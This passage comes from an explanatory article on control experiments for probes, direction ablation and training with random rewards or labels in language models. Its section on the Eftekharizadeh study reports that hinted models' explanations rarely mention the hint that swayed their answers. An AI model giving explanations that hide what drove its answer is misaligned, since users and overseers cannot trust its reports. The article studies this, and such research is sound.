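| one random label per word | the probe memorised a label for each word | whether the network had to be trained |
| labels shuffled among examples | chance, or a leak from the test data | how much the probe can memorise |
| random network weights | the input and the untrained architecture were enough | whether the probe memorised with the trained network's help |
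| surface features in place of activations | the wording alone gives the answer away | whether the network uses the information |

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the last of these controls, a classifier trained on short sequences of characters from the text. It also compresses the activations with a random matrix. The compressed activations still contain part of the original information, so this is not a noise control.

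Barez and colleagues still recommend reporting a control task with every probe, but researchers have had to adapt it because word identity is not always the shortcut a probe can use. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used random tags as the control for parts of speech. For names, which can span several words, and for news topics, they instead compared the trained models with untrained networks.

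*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the correct answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives each position a single random label, which measures how well the probe can memorise positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, keeping each position's success rate. A probe that beats this second control must distinguish successful from unsuccessful states at the same position.

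*Refit the Probe* (2026) deals with the same shortcut by shuffling whole sequences of labels between examples. On three tasks, probes trained on the shuffled sequences scored within 0.3 points of the accuracy possible from position alone (50, 24 and 18 per cent). Probes trained on the true labels scored between 94 and 100 per cent.

### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

Even a highly selective probe does not show that the network uses the information. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves this by adding an extra number to a network's last hidden layer and giving it a weight of zero in the output layer. A probe can read the number perfectly, but the network's predictions stay the same.

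To test whether the network uses a property, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. The weights of a linear probe for a yes-or-no property define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can remove the part of each activation that lies along it. But removing part of an activation may disrupt the network regardless of what that part represents, so this test also needs a noise control.

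Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, built such a control to study how language models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation was nevertheless sensitive to the hint. The test had four steps:

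1. Record the activations for each question twice, with hints that name two different wrong options, and subtract one from the other.
2. Use these differences to estimate the effect of each option letter. For a new question, the direction v runs from the effect of one letter to that of the other.
3. Remove the part of the activation h that lies along this direction, replacing h with h − (h·v)v, at the point where the model is about to answer.
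4. Measure how far the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation moves towards what it would be with the other hint.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the estimated letter effects explained about 95 per cent of the variation in the differences for new questions. Removing the direction moved the prediction 0.28 per cent as far as changing the hint did. This effect was tiny but statistically clear, and larger than that of random directions drawn to match the overall spread of the activations.

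The stricter control randomly renamed the option letters for each question, then fitted and removed a direction in the same way. These shuffled-label directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, but Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the upper confidence limit for this share had to be below 50 per cent. The size of the change to the activations does not explain the result, because removing the shuffled-label directions typically changed them 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as removing the real ones.

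Because of the control, we can't treat the whole effect as evidence that the explanation depends on which option the hint named. The explanation might still use the hint in a way that this test cannot detect. The control may also be too strict. Each shuffled-label direction is a weighted sum of real differences between hints, and the letters account for nearly all of those differences, so the direction probably contains some information about the hints. Removing it could therefore do some of the same damage. The control is also imperfect because the renaming changes which pairs of letters occur together, as Eftekharizadeh mentions.

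A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed a version of the test that replaces the part of the activation along v with its value under the other hint. The effect was even smaller, at 0.047 per cent of the effect of changing the hint. The model may have passed only because the edits along the real directions were larger. They changed the activations about three times as much as edits along the shuffled-label directions and about 12 times as much as edits along the random ones.

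## Do language models need correct labels and rewards to improve?

Language models get better at mathematics when researchers reward them for correct answers. The random-target control for this kind of training assigns rewards at random instead of checking the answers. In 2025, one widely used model's accuracy rose almost three quarters as much with random rewards as with rewards for correct answers.

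### Rewards for checked answers

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at each problem, picking every token at random according to its own probabilities. A program compares each final answer with the right one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), turns each reward r into an advantage, which measures how the attempt did compared with the others at the same problem:

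A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

If 4 out of 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong attempt has −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in attempts with a negative advantage. The model is never given a worked solution, so the rewards are its only information about which answers are correct.

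*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared correct rewards with random ones, using the same model, problems and algorithm. In the random condition, each attempt had a one-half probability of being rewarded, whatever its answer. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, which scored 49.4 per cent on the 500 problems of MATH-500 before this training. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, random rewards added 21.4, and rewarding only a particular wrong answer to each problem added 24.1. With random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse.

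### Why a coin toss should teach nothing on average

In the plain policy gradient, the simplest version of this training, the average update is the average of r · ∇log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model writes attempt y. If the reward does not depend on the attempt, the average splits into two factors:

average of r × average of ∇log π(y).

The second factor is always zero. Each attempt occurs with probability π(y), and ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), so

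Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. Suppose a model writes code in 65 per cent of its attempts at solving problems and uses ordinary words in the other 35 per cent. Rewarding a code attempt raises the log-odds of code by an amount proportional to 0.35, and rewarding an attempt in words lowers them by an amount proportional to 0.65. If a coin flip decides each reward, every attempt has the same chance of being rewarded. Code then earns more rewards in total, but each one changes the log-odds less, so the average change is zero (0.65 × 0.35 − 0.35 × 0.65 = 0). If code attempts are correct more often, rewarding only correct answers raises the log-odds of code on average.

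GRPO's advantage also averages zero when rewards are random. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised answers are correct too, so the correctness of the rewarded answers doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Random updates that average to zero can still move an individual run away from its starting point in either direction, and a few runs may end up much better by luck.

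### How clipping can break the balance

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of attempts, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. To prevent large changes, GRPO maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. Shao and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Once a token has become more than 20 per cent more likely, a positive advantage has no further effect on it, but a negative one still does. Once it has become more than 20 per cent less likely, only a positive advantage has an effect.

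With random rewards, upward and downward pushes have the same average size, μ. They cancel inside the range but not outside it:

| Change in the token's probability | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| down by more than 20% (ρ < 0.8) | +μ∇ρ |
| within 20% | 0 |
| up by more than 20% (ρ > 1.2) | −μ∇ρ |

Clipping therefore pushes probabilities back towards where they were, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. It cannot push down a token with a probability of 0.85, because the probability would first have to exceed 1.02. It can only push the token back up if its probability falls below 0.68. But it pushes down a token with a probability of 0.02 as soon as that probability passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues suggest that this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

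One such habit, writing Python code, was useful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. The Llama models and the basic OLMo2 model had no comparable habit. A further-trained version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but was right only 21 per cent of the time when it did and 40 per cent when it did not.

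### Is clipping really the cause?

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. Without clipping, the model no longer improved on average, and the average probability of its tokens stayed about the same instead of rising. But two of the three ways also cut the number of updates to an eighth. With the third, which simply switched clipping off, results varied widely and some runs reached high accuracy. The researchers called the role of clipping a conjecture in the first version of the paper, but they present it as an established effect in the abstract of the 2026 revision.

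In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part points a different way each time and largely cancels out, while a bias accumulates. If the bias always pointed the same way and was 17 times smaller, its accumulated effect would match that of the unclipped part after about 290 (17²) updates. Shao and colleagues made 2,400 updates, eight in each of 300 training steps.

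Both groups found that clipping makes the model's output more predictable, but they disagree about whether this improves accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy also improved in runs where the output became less predictable, so strengthening the model's existing tendencies through clipping cannot be the only way random rewards improve accuracy.

### A different prompt gives most of the same gain

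Much of the improvement was possible without any training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. Putting a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem also raised accuracy, to 68.8 per cent. Training on random rewards raised it to 70.8 per cent, 2 points higher. Other meaningless prompts did not always help.

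The starting score of 49.4 per cent therefore understates what the model could already do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question, substantially lowered the accuracy of the original Qwen models. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few solved examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

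The random-reward arm measures how much better a model gets at using its existing abilities, relative to its performance with a particular starting prompt. A better starting prompt shrinks that gain without changing what the model knows.

### Had the model seen the test?

Some of those abilities may come from having memorised the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 per cent. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly.

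This explanation is compatible with clipping, because clipping favours tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, and a memorised answer consists of such tokens.

To test the model on problems it could not have memorized, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, trained on 700 and tested on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on the five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. However, the two rewards differed in more than correctness. The correct reward was a score between 0 and 1 that rose as the answer got closer, because the model almost never hit the exact decimal, while the random reward was still a coin toss. Useful habits may also help less with long calculations than with MATH-500. The experiment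 shows that random rewards do not help on every task, but it does not show that memorization caused the gain on MATH-500.

Shao and colleagues' own results on newer problems support the same conclusion, though each of the two test sets has only 30 questions. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American school competition, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' release, uninformative rewards lost most of their benefit, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage.

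Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for where the network stores memorised answers. They treated MATH-500 questions as memorised if the model got them wrong before training on uninformative rewards and right afterwards. Restoring the original weights in part of three middle layers lowered accuracy on a sample of these questions from 98 to 86 per cent, but left it at 70 per cent on LiveMathBench. They then used a probe to detect prompts that seemed to trigger memorised answers, and weakened 50 units in one of those layers whenever the probe detected one. This intervention was triggered on 79 of 128 supposedly memorised questions and on none of 100 LiveMathBench questions.

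The weakened model still answered 109 of the 128 questions correctly, so most of the new correct answers did not depend on those units alone. The definition of a memorised question is also loose. Yan and colleagues selected questions that the original model had failed, but it got 78 per cent of the sampled ones right when they tested it again. Some of these questions had probably moved from wrong to right through chance or a better answer format. Memory seems to contribute to the gain on MATH-500, but the experiment does not show that memory accounts for most of the gain.

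### Does the model's starting point decide?

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. If n of 16 attempts are correct, correct rewards give those attempts a total advantage of n(16 − n)/16, before division by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this total by an amount whose variance is n(16 − n)/64. The variance is 1 when 8 attempts are correct, 0.75 when 12 are, and 0.23 when 15 are. Training on random rewards should therefore be steadier for a very accurate model.

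But the average loss is also n(16 − n)/16, which equals the entire signal from correct rewards. The model therefore explains why accuracy fluctuates less, but doesn't explain why it should rise. The formula also gives the same variance for 4 correct attempts as for 12. Chen and colleagues add that with a strong language model, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers, but this too only concerns how much harm the noise does and doesn't explain a rise in accuracy.

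Their experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, although its training data may also have included the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much gain when it was trained on harder problems. The Llama result does not rule out memorization, however, because Chen and colleagues describe both that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

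Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model's starting state from the effect of the quality of its attempts. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to train it on more selective, task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination. They then tested the models on newly generated school arithmetic, which the models could not have memorised.

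| Who wrote the attempts | Average gain, earlier version (from 2.5%) | Average gain, later version (from 13.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| later version | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later version gained more from either set of attempts. The number of correct attempts in each group was the same for both learners, so it cannot explain the difference.

Part of that difference could be arithmetic. A model at 13.5 per cent can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. If random updates move its log-odds of a correct answer by 2 in either direction with equal probability, it ends at 53.6 or 2.1 per cent, an average gain of about 14 points. From 2.5 per cent, the average gain is less than 6 points. An update that is zero on average can therefore raise average accuracy, because accuracy is not a linear function of the parameters. This explanation does not work for Qwen2.5-Math-7B,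 which started near 50 per cent, where equal movements in log-odds up and down cancel.

In a second experiment, which held starting accuracy constant, Mao and colleagues trained a slightly later version of OLMo-2-7B on questions made of random tokens, with no right answer. In half the runs, the questions kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and end with a number in a set format. Accuracy on real problems rose in these runs from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. To raise accuracy, the updates apparently have to act on how the model responds to a maths problem, even if the training questions contain no problem to solve. Either better formatting or steadier reasoning could produce such a gain.

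The 68.5 per cent is the best of 32 runs. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards contain no information about correctness, because training would proceed in the same way if a checker counted different answers as correct. They suggest that such rewards could avoid the problem Hewitt and Liang raised, that a probe can learn the task from its labels. But picking the best run requires the correct answers, so only the average over runs is free of information about correctness. Across 12 versions of the model from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three.

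### Random labels in a prompt

A similar control requires no training. Users can put a few labelled examples in a prompt, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and ask the model to label a new review. Replacing the labels with random ones cannot damage or improve the network, because its weights stay fixed.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested random labels in prompts on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels. Replacing the labels with random English words did more harm, often 5 to 16 points, and so did taking the example texts from an unrelated source. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. This resembles the effect of the maths instruction in the random-token experiment.

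Later studies found that correct labels do matter. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that the effect of correct labels varies greatly with the task, the model and the wording of the prompt, which an average over many datasets can hide. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger test that reversed every label. A model given random labels has no consistent rule to follow, so it may rely on what it learned in training and still do well. Reversing the labels tests whether the model will follow a consistent rule that contradicts that training. The answers of small models mostly did not follow the reversed labels, while the accuracy of one large model fell from 90 to 22.5 per cent, far below chance, because its answers did.

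*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that the probabilities a model gives to its answers almost always depend on the labels, even where accuracy hardly changes. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) found that models given hundreds of examples or more could overcome preferences from pretraining that they could not overcome with a few. The small effect in 2022 was therefore partly due to the models, the number of examples and the choice of measure.

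### What correct rewards add

The difference between a model's gain from correct rewards and its gain from random rewards measures how much information about correctness helps that model on a particular test. This difference varies greatly across models and tests.

| Model and test | Random rewards | Correct rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | +21.4 | +29.1 | 7.7 |
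| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | +10.2 | +15.3 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B early in pretraining, new arithmetic | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining, new arithmetic | +4.3 | +79.5 | 75.2 |

The last row, which uses the same kind of control, supports the conclusion that correct rewards can teach a lot, even though the MATH-500 result alone might suggest they teach little. Early in pretraining, neither reward helped, probably because the model could not yet do enough of the task for rewards to reinforce.

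Even for Qwen, correct rewards may teach more than the 7.7-point difference measures. They could also have taught the model to write code, but random rewards produced that change by another route, so the subtraction removes it. The models trained with correct and random rewards seem to have improved in different ways. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from every answer that contained Python, correct rewards still helped, but rewards for properly formatted answers no longer did.

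Varying the share of wrong rewards is a more sensitive test than comparing only the two extremes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty reward checks. If a check accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − a − b.

J is zero for a coin toss. In one of the studies they review, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the maths model, improved from 4.8 to 75.9 per cent on MATH-500 with correct rewards. It still reached 72.0 per cent when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. When they reversed half, it learned nothing. This model could therefore tolerate many wrong rewards as long as most were correct. The tolerance also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when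 only 30 per cent were reversed.

On Wu and colleagues' random arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, a gain that better formatting can't easily explain. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass that mark even with correct rewards, and with uninformative ones it fell below its starting accuracy. Testing random rewards on only one of these models would not have revealed this difference, and testing Qwen only on MATH-500 could not have shown whether it had gained a new skill or was relying on old habits and remembered answers.
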